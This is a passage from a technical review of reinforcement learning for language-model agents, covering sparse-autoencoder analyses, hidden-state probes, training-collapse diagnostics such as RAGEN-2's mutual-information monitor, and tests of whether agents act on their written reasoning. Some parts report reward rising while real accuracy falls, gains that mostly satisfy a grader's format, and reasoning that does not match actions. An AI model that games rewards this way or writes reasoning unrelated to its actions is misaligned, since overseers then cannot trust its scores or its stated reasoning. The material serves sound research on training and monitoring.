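An agent can work in the same order at the end of training as at the start. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a 4-billion-parameter coding agent, sorted 576,592 tool calls by their place in the attempt. In both its earliest and its latest training rollouts, the agent inspected first, then edited, then verified.

To show that a behaviour is new, a study would need to show that the base model does not produce it with the same prompt, tools and turn limit, and that neither the prompt nor any demonstrations supplied it. This requires many samples from the base model, because rare behaviours are easy to miss. A behaviour that occurs in one attempt in a thousand has only a 34% chance of appearing in a sample of 420 attempts. But it would appear about 65 times in the roughly 65,000 attempts generated by the OpenHands run, even if its frequency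 never rose, and the reward could reinforce it each time. A study that missed it in the base model could then mistake it for new. Since a language model gives almost any text some probability, "new" can only mean too rare to find within a stated number of samples. Researchers can separately test whether the behaviour contributes to success by blocking it and seeing whether success falls.

### Which internal features change?

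Counting behaviours leaves open what has changed inside the model. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a different group from the one behind *LEGO-RL*, studied this with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few "features". Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and people can often interpret it from the text on which it is most active. Separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 at one checkpoint has no relation to feature 500 at another. Their method avoids this by using one autoencoder throughout:

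1. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems and saved 13 checkpoints, including the base model.
2. They ran prompts through every checkpoint and recorded the activations near the end of the network, at layer 27 of 28.
3. They trained a single autoencoder on all these activations together. It has 12,288 features, of which 32 can be active at once.
4. They froze the autoencoder and measured how far each feature had drifted, by subtracting its average activation in the base model from its average at the last checkpoint.
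5. They examined the text on which the most changed features were active.
6. They "steered" the base model by adding the directions $d_f$ of the strengthened features to its activations, $x' = x + \alpha \sum_f d_f$, and tried several strengths $\alpha$.

Most of the change was in about ten features. The strengthened ones were active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the markers around mathematical notation, and the weakened ones on connecting phrases and the people, objects and units in a problem. Steering reproduced the gain from training:

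| Model | Correct, in the required format | Correct, in any format | Uses the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base, steered at $\alpha = 10$ | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but the scores in the table give 114% on the measure that training rewarded. Steering added 14.2 points and reinforcement learning added 12.5, a difference well within the margin of error. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning was in format. The trained model put its answers where the grader could find them, but its rate of correct answers in any format rose by only about 3 points.

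Longer training had a larger effect, with correct answers in any format reaching 40.8% after 2,000 further steps. The researchers also found a set of features tied to arithmetic. Removing them from a trained model cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, but forcing them on in the base model recovered only about 6 points of the roughly 34-point gain. A few fixed directions can therefore reproduce the change in format, but not the part of the gain that involves calculation.

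The autoencoder does not explain slightly more than half of the variance in the activations, so a change in that part would not show up as a feature. It also learns from activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has started its answer. Steering shows that these features are enough to produce the gain, but training may have produced it differently. The paper announces a test with artificial tasks to see whether training can create a wholly new feature, but gives no results. The experiments used a small model answering single questions, with causal results only at 1.5 billion parameters. An agent that must track a changing environment might need to learn something quite different.

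### Does the agent track hidden state?

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) studied tasks in which the agent must track something it cannot see to succeed. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as it receives symbols. In the parity task, for example, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and it earns a reward of 1 only if the machine finishes in an accepting state.

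Because the machine is fully known, Allchin could calculate the best possible result. Let $V(q, r)$ be the chance of success from state $q$ with $r$ steps left, and $\delta(q,a)$ the state that follows $q$ after symbol $a$. Then $V(q,0)$ is 1 for an accepting state and 0 for any other, and

$$V(q, r) = 0.5 \max_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1) + 0.5\, \mathbb{E}_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1)$$

The first term covers steps the agent controls, and the second covers random ones. Dividing the agent's success rate by this optimum gives a score where 1 means perfect play.

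To test whether the agent tracks the state, Allchin trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the true state from the agent's internal activations. A separate copy of the network, trained on labelled examples, predicted the state almost perfectly, so when the probe failed on an agent trained by reward, the cause was the training and not the network's size or design.

With a weak learning algorithm, agents on the parity task scored 0.66, about the same as random play (0.67), and the probe did no better than chance. Training with PPO raised the score to about 0.8, but the probe recovered only part of the state. Allchin then generated 153 new automata. In 103 of them, no symbol merges two states, so the agent has to keep a running count rather than rely on the last few symbols. Agents failed the probe on 86 of these 103 and on 20 of the other 50.

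One likely cause is that the reward carries little information about early actions. In the parity task, a single random symbol later makes even and odd equally likely, whatever the agent did before. An untrained agent does not react to later symbols, so its early choice can affect the outcome only if it controls every remaining step. With ten steps left, the chance of controlling them all is $0.5^{10}$, about one in a thousand.

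Agents rarely earned high reward without tracking the state. Of the 106 automata on which they failed the probe, they scored 0.85 or more on only two. But on a task that required the sequence to end in 1000, the agent scored only 0.41 even though the probe could read the state well. A low score can therefore mean either that the agent doesn't track the state or that it tracks the state but fails to act on it.

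These results come from small recurrent networks that started with random weights. Allchin also ran a preliminary version on Qwen2.5-3B, using a task with seven states and eight steps. An agent that responded only to the latest symbol could earn 71% of the best possible reward, and one that used the last four symbols could earn 96%. All six runs spent time between 47% and 68%. Five then climbed to 95% or more, and four of those five later collapsed to below random play. Before any reinforcement learning, the probe could already read the state from the model with 0.87 accuracy (chance was about 0.14), so reward had not taught the model to represent it. In two collapsed checkpoints, the probe could still read the state, although the agent no longer acted on it successfully.

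The probe can show that information about the state is present in the activations, but not that the agent uses it. Allchin also had the language model act without writing any reasoning, so it could not keep the count in its text. Most language model agents can write reasoning, and the experiment doesn't show whether reward would teach them to keep a count there.

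## Why does training collapse, and which measurements give warning?

Many agents collapse during training, as did most of Allchin's successful language model runs. Reward rises for a while, then drops and stays down, and the agent's text often becomes repetitive or gibberish. Researchers can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but they lose the compute spent since then, so they look for measurements that change before reward does.

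### The Echo Trap

Wang and colleagues studied collapse in Sokoban, FrozenLake, WebShop and a game called Bandit, using the training loop described earlier. In Bandit, the agent chooses once between two options with symbolic names, such as Dragon and Phoenix. One option always gives a reward of 0.15. The other gives 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is higher.

On Bandit and Sokoban, agents improved at first and then collapsed under both PPO and GRPO. PPO collapsed later, probably because its critic gives smoother reward estimates. On FrozenLake, GRPO was more stable. The ice makes the outcome of a move so unpredictable that a critic has difficulty estimating the value of a position, and its errors add noise to the updates. On WebShop, where the base model already did fairly well, both methods succeeded over 100 rounds.

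The Bandit agent's responses show the change. Before training, the agent associated Dragon with patience and strength and Phoenix with speed and creativity in one response, and argued in another that Phoenix probably paid more. By step 150 the responses were nearly identical. The agent said it would pick Dragon and picked it, without giving a reason. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. Training reinforces a phrase that happens to precede a rewarded action, the phrase appears in more of the next round's rollouts, and training reinforces it again. Eventually the agent produces few alternatives to compare.

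Repetition does harm if updates continue when the rollouts no longer differ in any useful way. It isn't a failure in itself. Dragon was the better option in this example, and an agent that has learned the answer to a one-choice game doesn't need to deliberate.

### Which signs came first?

Wang and colleagues tracked average reward, entropy, the spread of rewards among rollouts from the same starting position, and the gradient norm, which measures how strongly a batch pushes on the weights. In the PPO runs the signs appeared in this order:

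| Environment | Reward spread | Average reward | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Drops at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Spikes at step 90 |
| Bandit | Reaches its low around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Spikes at step 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Spikes at step 110 |

Reward spread gave about 50 steps of warning on FrozenLake but none on Sokoban. Runs seldom recovered after the gradient spiked, so a spike is a reason to stop the run.

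The spread of rewards can also fall because the agent is improving. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ and the reward is 1 or 0, the standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5, and about 0.22 when $p$ is 0.05 or 0.95. The spread therefore shrinks both when the agent masters a task and when it almost always fails, and only the average reward shows which has happened. An agent that performs well can still collapse later. In the FrozenLake run, the spread dropped while the agent was performing near its best, and the agent collapsed 50 steps later.

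Wang and colleagues concluded that a steady decline in entropy is healthy and that sudden rises accompany collapse, as in their GRPO runs on Bandit and Sokoban.

### StarPO-S

Their remedy, StarPO-S, trains only on the starting positions where the agent's results vary most. For each position $s_0$ it computes

$$U(s_0) = \text{Std}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0)}[R(\tau)]$$

and keeps the positions with the highest values. On FrozenLake with PPO, training without the filter stayed stable for about 100 steps. Keeping 75% of the rollouts extended this to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented collapse for the whole run. The default is stricter still, at 25%, which leaves two of the eight positions in each round. GRPO benefited less than PPO, and WebShop agents gained little because their rewards already varied widely.

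StarPO-S also removes the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets successful rollouts change the policy more. In PPO runs, each of these changes raised peak success and delayed collapse.

An agent can learn very little even when training is stable. Agents trained with StarPO-S solved 20.3% of Sokoban puzzles, while supervised training on 1,000 examples from a search program reached 74.6%. On FrozenLake, the rates were 21.8% and 23%. Collapse therefore accounted for only a small part of the agent's poor performance on Sokoban.

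### Reasoning that no longer depends on the input

*RAGEN-2*, from much of the same team, identifies a kind of collapse that entropy cannot detect. Let $X$ be everything the agent has read before it reasons at a given turn, and $Z$ the reasoning it then writes. The policy writes $z$ with probability $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$, and averaging this over inputs gives the overall probability $p(z)$. Three quantities follow:

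$$H(Z) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(z)], \quad H(Z \mid X) = -\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)], \quad I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)}{p(z)}\right]$$

For any $x$ and $z$, $-\log p(z)$ equals $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)}{p(z)} - \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)$. Taking the average of both sides gives

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The total variety of the reasoning is the sum of $I(X;Z)$, the variety that comes from differences between inputs, and $H(Z \mid X)$, the variety that remains when the input is fixed. The usual entropy monitors track only $H(Z \mid X)$. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much a piece of reasoning reveals about which input produced it.

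Suppose an agent faces four equally likely puzzles ($X$) and has four equally likely ways of reasoning ($Z$) about each, with no overlap between puzzles. $H(Z)$ is 4 bits because there are 16 ways in all, $H(Z \mid X)$ is 2 bits because there are four per puzzle, and the mutual information is the difference, 2 bits. A second agent uses the same four stock passages equally often for every puzzle. Its $H(Z \mid X)$ is also 2 bits, but its $H(Z)$ is only 2 bits, so the mutual information is zero. An entropy monitor that measures $H(Z \mid X)$ would show 2 bits for both agents.

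*RAGEN-2* calls the second agent's condition template collapse, and distinguishes four cases:

| | Reasoning depends on the input | Reasoning ignores the input |
|---|---|---|
| Varied for a given input | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| Nearly fixed for a given input | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

An entropy bonus can make matters worse by reducing the mutual information. For example, if it adds 1 bit of variety within each puzzle but only half a bit across all puzzles, the mutual information falls by half a bit.

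### Estimating the mutual information

Computing $p(z)$ exactly would mean averaging over every possible input. *RAGEN-2* approximates it by scoring each piece of reasoning against the other inputs in the same batch:

1. Take $P$ inputs with $G$ pieces of reasoning for each.
2. Place each piece of reasoning after each of the $P$ inputs and record its log-probability under the current model. $L_{i,k,j}$ is the score of the $k$-th piece from input $i$ when it follows input $j$. The model only scores existing text here and writes nothing new.
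3. For each piece, find the input that makes it most probable. Retrieval accuracy is the share of cases in which this is the true source. If the reasoning ignores the input, accuracy falls to chance, $1/P$, which is 1.56% with 64 inputs and 12.5% with eight.
4. For a finer measure, compare the log-probability under the true input with the log of the average probability over all the inputs, and divide by the length of the text:

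$$\hat{I} = \frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i,k} \frac{1}{|Z_{i,k}|}\left(L_{i,k,i} - \log \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j} e^{L_{i,k,j}}\right)$$

This difference is close to zero under template collapse. Another version divides the difference by a running standard deviation to keep it steadier during training. The method needs no second model. With eight inputs and 16 pieces each, it computes 1,024 scores.

Before division by length, the estimate cannot exceed $\log P$, or 3 bits for eight inputs, because the average over inputs includes the true one. A high value also does not mean that the reasoning is good. If an agent began every turn by restating the puzzle, its text would be easy to match to its source even if it then ignored what it had copied.

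In unfiltered training of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the mutual information estimate fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Checking the output format didn't give reliable warning, because some runs with low mutual information still followed the required format almost perfectly.

### Is low reward variance the cause?

*RAGEN-2* explains template collapse by dividing each update into a part that comes from the rewards and a part that comes from regularisation (the KL penalty and the entropy bonus), which does not depend on reward. When the researchers sorted inputs into six groups by reward variance, the gradient from rewards grew with the variance and the gradient from regularisation stayed flat. Regularisation therefore makes up more of the update on inputs where all attempts score about the same. It pushes the model towards text that is varied and close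 to what the reference model would write, whatever the puzzle.

A short proof supports the first half of this account. Write $s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ for the direction that makes $z$ more probable, and let the advantage $A$ be the reward minus its mean for that input. The reward gradient is $\mathbb{E}[A s]$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[A^2 \mid x]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2 \mid x]} = \sqrt{\text{Var}(R \mid x)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2 \mid x]}$$

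If the variance falls by a factor of 100, the upper limit on the gradient falls by a factor of 10.

However, GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. The mean of $A^2$ is then 1, and the limit no longer depends on the variance unless the variance is exactly zero. For GRPO, an appendix to *RAGEN-2* argues instead that the division amplifies noise. With $K$ rollouts, the mean squared error of the gradient estimate is at least

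$$\frac{1}{K} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2(x)}{\text{Var}(R \mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2 \mid x]$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the part of the reward variance that comes from chance and not from what the agent wrote. In Sokoban the same moves always earn the same reward, so $\sigma^2$ is zero for a complete attempt and the result sets no minimum at all. Yet filtering out low-variance puzzles raised GRPO's success on Sokoban by 9 points, so this theory can't be the whole explanation.

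*RAGEN-2* also tested the cause directly by ranking the Sokoban puzzles in each round by reward variance and training four separate agents, each on one quarter of the ranking.

| Puzzles used for training | Success | Mutual-information score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 |

The lowest quarter did slightly better than the quarter above it, although *RAGEN-2* describes success as falling steadily from top to bottom. With 512 test puzzles, the only clear difference in success is the gap of about 9 points between the upper and lower halves.

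The experiment shows that agents learn little from puzzles on which all their attempts score alike. It doesn't show that regularisation does the damage, since an agent trained without it would also have little to learn from those puzzles. A better test would train on the lowest quarter with the KL penalty and entropy bonus switched off. If regularisation were erasing the link between input and reasoning, weakening regularisation should restore that link. Another result in *RAGEN-2* counts against this explanation, because changing the strength of the KL penalty or entropy bonus mostly changed entropy and had much less effect on mutual information.

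### What filtering gains

The filter in *RAGEN-2* ranks inputs by reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for 90% of the total variance. If eight puzzles have variances of 6, 5, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the filter keeps the first three, which account for 14 of the total 15. On Sokoban it kept an average of 3.2 puzzles out of eight. *DAPO*'s filter removes only inputs whose rewards have no variance.

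The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, FrozenLake, mathematics questions and Countdown, a game where the player uses arithmetic to reach a target number. The table gives the best success rate in each run, without and with the filter. Dr. GRPO is a variant from Liu and colleagues that does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Mathematics | Countdown |
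|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9% | 67.0 → 77.9% | 92.6 → 93.2% | 97.9 → 97.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3% | 66.8 → 68.9% | 90.8 → 93.6% | 95.7 → 97.3% |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1% | 70.9 → 67.9% | 91.2 → 92.4% | 95.7 → 97.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7% | 23.2 → 23.8% | 91.2 → 92.6% | 96.5 → 97.9% |

(FrozenLake scores are much higher than in the 2025 study partly because this version is far less slippery. A move goes in the intended direction 98% of the time.)

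Filtering produced its largest gains on Sokoban with PPO. With Dr. GRPO, whose advantages fit the assumption behind the bound, it made almost no difference on Sokoban. The size of the Sokoban gain with other settings is also uncertain. Elsewhere in *RAGEN-2*, filtering raised success from 15.6% to 23.6% in one comparison and from 17% to 38% in another. An unfiltered run that made one attempt at each of 128 puzzles also reached 23.6%, so more varied batches alone may provide some of the benefit. Filtering also shortened each training step by 26% to 41% because fewer rollouts entered the update.

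Filtering by reward variance works only if the variance reflects what the agent did. In FrozenLake, the filter kept a clear advantage up to 50% randomness but had none at 80% to 100%, where rewards differ mainly because of luck and the filter selects puzzles whose outcomes varied by chance. *RAGEN-2* suggests checking beforehand whether some inputs have much more reward variance than others, by dividing the standard deviation of the variances by their mean. This ratio was above 1 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped, and 0.33 in a FrozenLake setting where filtering lowered performance by 5 points. Three cases are too few to set a threshold.

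### How reliable is mutual information as a warning?

Across runs with different filtering and regularisation, the best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Mutual information tracked success more closely, but a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in rank. Some of the correlation may also come from the filter, which tends to raise both mutual information and success. Because the correlation was measured across runs, it doesn't show how early mutual information would warn of a collapse within one run.

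Several Sokoban runs in *RAGEN-2* go against the pattern:

- Training on half of the attempts at each puzzle, chosen for their extreme rewards, raised success from 12.9% to 16.8% but lowered the mutual-information score from 0.83 to 0.20.
- A filter that keeps every puzzle with at least 20% of the highest variance gave the best success in its comparison, at 45%. Its retrieval accuracy was 36%, below the 54% of the unfiltered run.
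- Filtering by response length gave the highest retrieval accuracy, 91%, but success peaked at 16% and the run collapsed.

So an agent can improve while the mutual information between its reasoning and the input is low, and it can collapse even when its reasoning is easy to match to the input. Mutual information is useful for detecting template collapse, which entropy misses, but it isn't a general measure of reasoning quality.

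### When failed attempts damage good behaviour

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compares explanations for the collapse of search agents, including low reward variance. Another explanation is that GRPO penalises a good search if the agent then answers wrongly, because the whole rollout shares one advantage.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) followed this effect in Qwen2.5 search agents in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*. They tracked the probability the model gave to its correct responses, which should rise with training. It stayed flat at first, then fell slowly from about step 60 to step 120, although reward was still rising and the gradient looked normal. After step 120 it dropped sharply, the gradient exploded and the run collapsed. Monitoring this probability could have given warning while reward was still rising.

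By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response. Deng and colleagues also applied one GRPO update per question, restoring the model's weights before each update. Late in training, the update made correct responses less probable on more than half of the questions. They then added a penalty that applies only when a response's probability falls, and only to the tokens responsible. The penalty stabilised training and raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average scores by a relative 45%.

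Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, found a related effect on ALFWorld and WebShop. To first order, and leaving out the learning rate, an update changes the average log-probability of a group of $G$ rollouts by

$$\sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j c_j$$

where $c_j$ measures how closely the gradient of rollout $j$ aligns with those of the whole group. If failed rollouts, with negative $A_j$, closely resemble the others, the sum can be negative, and good rollouts become less probable along with bad ones. Probability then spreads to text the model would rarely have written, and entropy rises. In the researchers' samples, repeated sentences and invented product details became more common at the same time.

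But the entropy then fell again. Varied rollouts interfere with each other less than similar ones, so the agent returned to successful behaviour until its rollouts became similar and the cycle restarted. A sudden rise in entropy may therefore be one phase of a cycle rather than the end of a run, which complicates the rule that healthy entropy declines steadily. Bad habits picked up in one cycle can still persist into the next. Adding a loss that separates the model's internal representations of correct and incorrect rollouts made training more stable, and raised one Llama model's success rate from 0% to 79.7%.

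Entropy can also both rise and fall during a single collapse. In *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), search agents first produced a mixture of letters and odd symbols, then repeated single words, while entropy rose and then fell. An alarm set only for low entropy would have missed the start of the collapse.

### Numerical errors and oversized updates

Some collapses may begin with a mismatch between two pieces of software. Training systems usually generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the difference is small on average but can reach 1.0, the maximum possible, for a few tokens. The update then treats the policy as having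 changed when it hasn't. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that the mismatch changes during training, and controlled it by repeatedly halving the learning rate.

Whether training collapses also depends on how the algorithm limits its updates. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from RAGEN's, compared algorithms using 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban and mathematics. Methods that let tokens outside the clipping range keep influencing the update tended to collapse, while those that clip according to the average change over a whole response improved steadily.

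StarPO-S removes the KL penalty, but in *ARLArena*, adding the penalty to GRPO raised success on ALFWorld by 18 points. The studies differ in models, tasks and starting points (*ARLArena* first trained its agents to imitate successful attempts), so neither result supports a general rule about the KL penalty.

### Setting an alarm

Few of these studies turn their signals into a rule for stopping a run. *RAGEN-2* does, ending training if reward variance stays below 10% of its early level for five rounds in a row, or if success on test puzzles stays below 1% for five checks. This saves compute, but researchers can't see whether a stopped run would have recovered. To evaluate any such rule, they would need to let runs continue after it is triggered and count how many improve.

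An alarm on the gradient norm needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter agent made one very large update at step 20. After that, its four attempts at each task were nearly identical, their advantages were zero, and the gradient norm fell from about 0.15 to 0.003. The agent had stopped learning, but the gradient norm showed no later spike.

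Reward can also keep rising as the agent gets worse. Over four earlier stages of the same project, the average training reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66, while the agent's score on outside tasks held at about 51 for three stages and then fell to 22.7. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), an account of training on one or a few processors, describes a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps as accuracy fell. Reward variance and gradient norm may look normal in such a run because they are computed from the same rewards and rollouts. Detecting the decline requires regular tests on tasks outside the training set, scored by something other than the training reward.

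## Do agents come to act on their written reasoning?

Mutual information can show that an agent's reasoning depends on its input, but the agent may still choose its actions without using that reasoning. A rising score may therefore mean that the agent is reasoning better, or that it has become better at guessing the next action directly and its written reasoning has no effect on what it does.

### Training with and without reasoning

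Wang and colleagues trained one set of agents to reason before each action and another to write only the answer. For this comparison, the Bandit options were named after professions. The agents learned to choose between Teacher and Engineer, then had to choose between Librarian and Trader. In a reversed version, the rewards were the opposite of what the professions suggest. Agents trained on Sokoban were tested on larger puzzles, puzzles drawn with unfamiliar symbols, and FrozenLake.

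| Test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 100% | 81.25% |
| Bandit, reversed | 67.58% | 56.25% |
| Sokoban | 21.48% | 20.73% |
| Sokoban, new symbols | 18.75% | 26.17% |
| Sokoban, larger puzzles | 2.34% | 2.73% |
| FrozenLake, after training on Sokoban | 19.92% | 19.53% |

Reasoning helped on Bandit, but that result comes from a single pair of test names and may not hold for others. On the other tests, reasoning made almost no difference, except with new symbols, where the agent without reasoning scored 7 points higher. A gap of that size is at the edge of what chance could produce with 256 test puzzles.

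Wang and colleagues suspect that agents' written reasoning fails to match their actions because the reward arrives late and is the same for a sound plan as for a lucky one. In one successful Sokoban rollout, the agent wrote that it had reached the target and needed to push it, but it was standing below the box, and targets can't be pushed. It then wrote that it would push a nonexistent box on its left. Its moves still solved the puzzle. The first turn pushed the box up into the target's row, the second took the agent around to the box's far side, and the third pushed the box onto the target. Training then reinforced the false sentences along with the moves. *GTR* (2025) describes similar failures in agents that see images. One ALFWorld agent, asked to put a keychain in a safe, described the same irrelevant lamp at two successive steps.

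Agents trained without reasoning sometimes start reasoning anyway. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with their reasoning mode switched off. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, but its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and contained ten times as many phrases like "wait" and "let me check". This doesn't seem to have happened in Wang and colleagues' runs, where the outputs of agents without reasoning stayed short throughout.

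Comparing separately trained agents also does not show what the reasoning does after training. Writing it might help an agent explore early in training and then become unnecessary.

### Why does the reasoning get shorter?

In Wang and colleagues' Sokoban runs, the average length of the reasoning fell from 307 tokens to 105 after 100 steps and 90 after 200. These counts seem to include the answer, because the agent that wrote only answers averaged 60 tokens at step 200. The reasoning itself may therefore have shrunk to about 30 tokens by then. On Bandit, the count fell from 66 to 18, against 12 for the agent that wrote only answers, so reasoning had almost disappeared on the task where it helped most. Length is therefore a poor guide to whether reasoning is useful. On the reversed Bandit, where the names are misleading, the count levelled off at about 31 tokens.

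*RAGEN-2* found the same decline in reasoning length in eight training runs, including runs on robot control, navigation and spatial puzzles, and treats it as a sign of template collapse. But one of the eight is a Sokoban run with the reward-variance filter, which helped keep the reasoning dependent on the puzzle. So reasoning can also get shorter while it still depends on the input.

Agents have sometimes shifted to easier work. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) rewards a model for research ideas that succeed when a program runs them. During training, the model's reasoning got shorter while its ideas stayed the same length, perhaps because longer reasoning went with complex ideas that often failed to run. Near the end of training, two ideas accounted for 119 of the 128 sampled.

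In other cases the task needs little reasoning. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) trains a model to produce a final answer from several candidate solutions, which already contain most of the reasoning needed. The model's own reasoning often shrank to a copy of the placeholder text in the instructions, and a version trained without reasoning was only slightly less accurate.

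### Forcing an action without reasoning

In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the group behind Dr. GRPO) tested the same agent with and without its reasoning at successive checkpoints. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) Normally the agent reasons and then acts, which gives a "reasoned action". To get a "prompt action", the researchers start the agent's response with the marker that opens an action, so the agent has to act at once, using only the task description, the history and the current observation.

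The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments), and BFCL (function calling). The main results come from agents trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate successful GPT-5.4 trajectories. The reinforcement learning checks are mostly in an appendix.

As training went on, reasoned actions and prompt actions both matched the reference action more often, and they increasingly agreed with each other. On unseen tasks, agents still succeeded more often with reasoning than without it, by about the same margin throughout training. GPT-5.4 also compared the two actions in identical situations, and its preference for the reasoned one stayed steady. These results suggest that training did not mainly improve the use of reasoning, which should have made reasoned actions improve more than prompt actions.

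Much of the gain therefore didn't require reasoning. But the value of reasoning can change even when the gap between success rates with and without it stays the same. Suppose success rises from 30% to 60% without reasoning and from 40% to 70% with it. The gap is 10 points both times. If reasoning never turns a success into a failure, it first prevents 10 of every 70 failures that occur without it (14%), and later 10 of every 40 (25%).

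### Swapping in a conflicting trace

Liu and colleagues also tested whether agents follow the prompt or the reasoning when the two point to different actions. They replaced the agent's reasoning with a randomly chosen trace that was written for another prompt and led to a different action, cut it off at various points, and forced the agent to act. Later checkpoints more often kept the action they had originally chosen for the prompt, and agents generally did so more on unfamiliar types of task than on familiar ones.

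The researchers conclude that training ties actions more closely to the prompt. But a reasoning trace from another prompt may concern different objects or a different goal, in which case a competent agent should ignore it. Some of the growing resistance to such traces could therefore come from better judgement about when reasoning is irrelevant.

Their explanation for the pattern starts from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it writes the next one. Let $\alpha_{t,i}$ be the weight that action token $t$ gives to earlier token $i$, and $v_i$ the information token $i$ passes on. The loss on the action then sends back the gradient

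$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial v_i} = \alpha_{t,i}\,\delta_t$$

where $\delta_t$ is the same for every earlier token. Tokens that receive more attention therefore receive more of the training signal along this route. Nearly 80% of attention went to the prompt, as did 73% to 85% of the gradient in a direct measurement. Training on the action thus mostly strengthens the path from prompt to action. In line with this, agreement between prompt and reasoned answers did not rise on mathematics and science questions, where prompts are short.

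These figures are total attention shares, and agent prompts are long. If a prompt had 900 tokens and the reasoning had 100, the prompt could receive 80% of the attention and each reasoning token would still get more than twice as much as each prompt token. The totals can explain why the direct path gets stronger, but they don't show that the reasoning is uninformative to the agent.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues stopped training on the final action in a random 30% of examples, while still training on the reasoning. With GRPO, this raised success on held-out tasks in every setting they report:

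| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44 → 52% | 22 → 24% | 61 → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86 → 89% | 40 → 44% | 63 → 69% |

On familiar tasks the gains were 0 to 4 points. In the supervised runs, the advantage of reasoned actions also generally grew on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but results on BFCL were mixed. This fits the explanation, but omitting part of the training signal can also reduce overfitting regardless of which tokens are omitted. Omitting the same number of randomly chosen tokens instead would show whether omitting action tokens has a specific effect.

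The appendix reports similar trends under GRPO. Prompt and reasoned actions agreed more over training, and later checkpoints were again harder to sway. There is less evidence for GRPO than for imitation. Imitation always pushes the agent towards the demonstrated action, while GRPO pushes it towards or away from its own action depending on the reward.

### Reinforcement learning on single questions

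Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied reinforcement learning directly, though on single questions and not on agents. They cut a model's reasoning off after each token and measured the probability $p_k$ that it would give its final answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens. The score for causal importance is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

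where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A model that is as sure of its answer before reasoning as after it scores zero.

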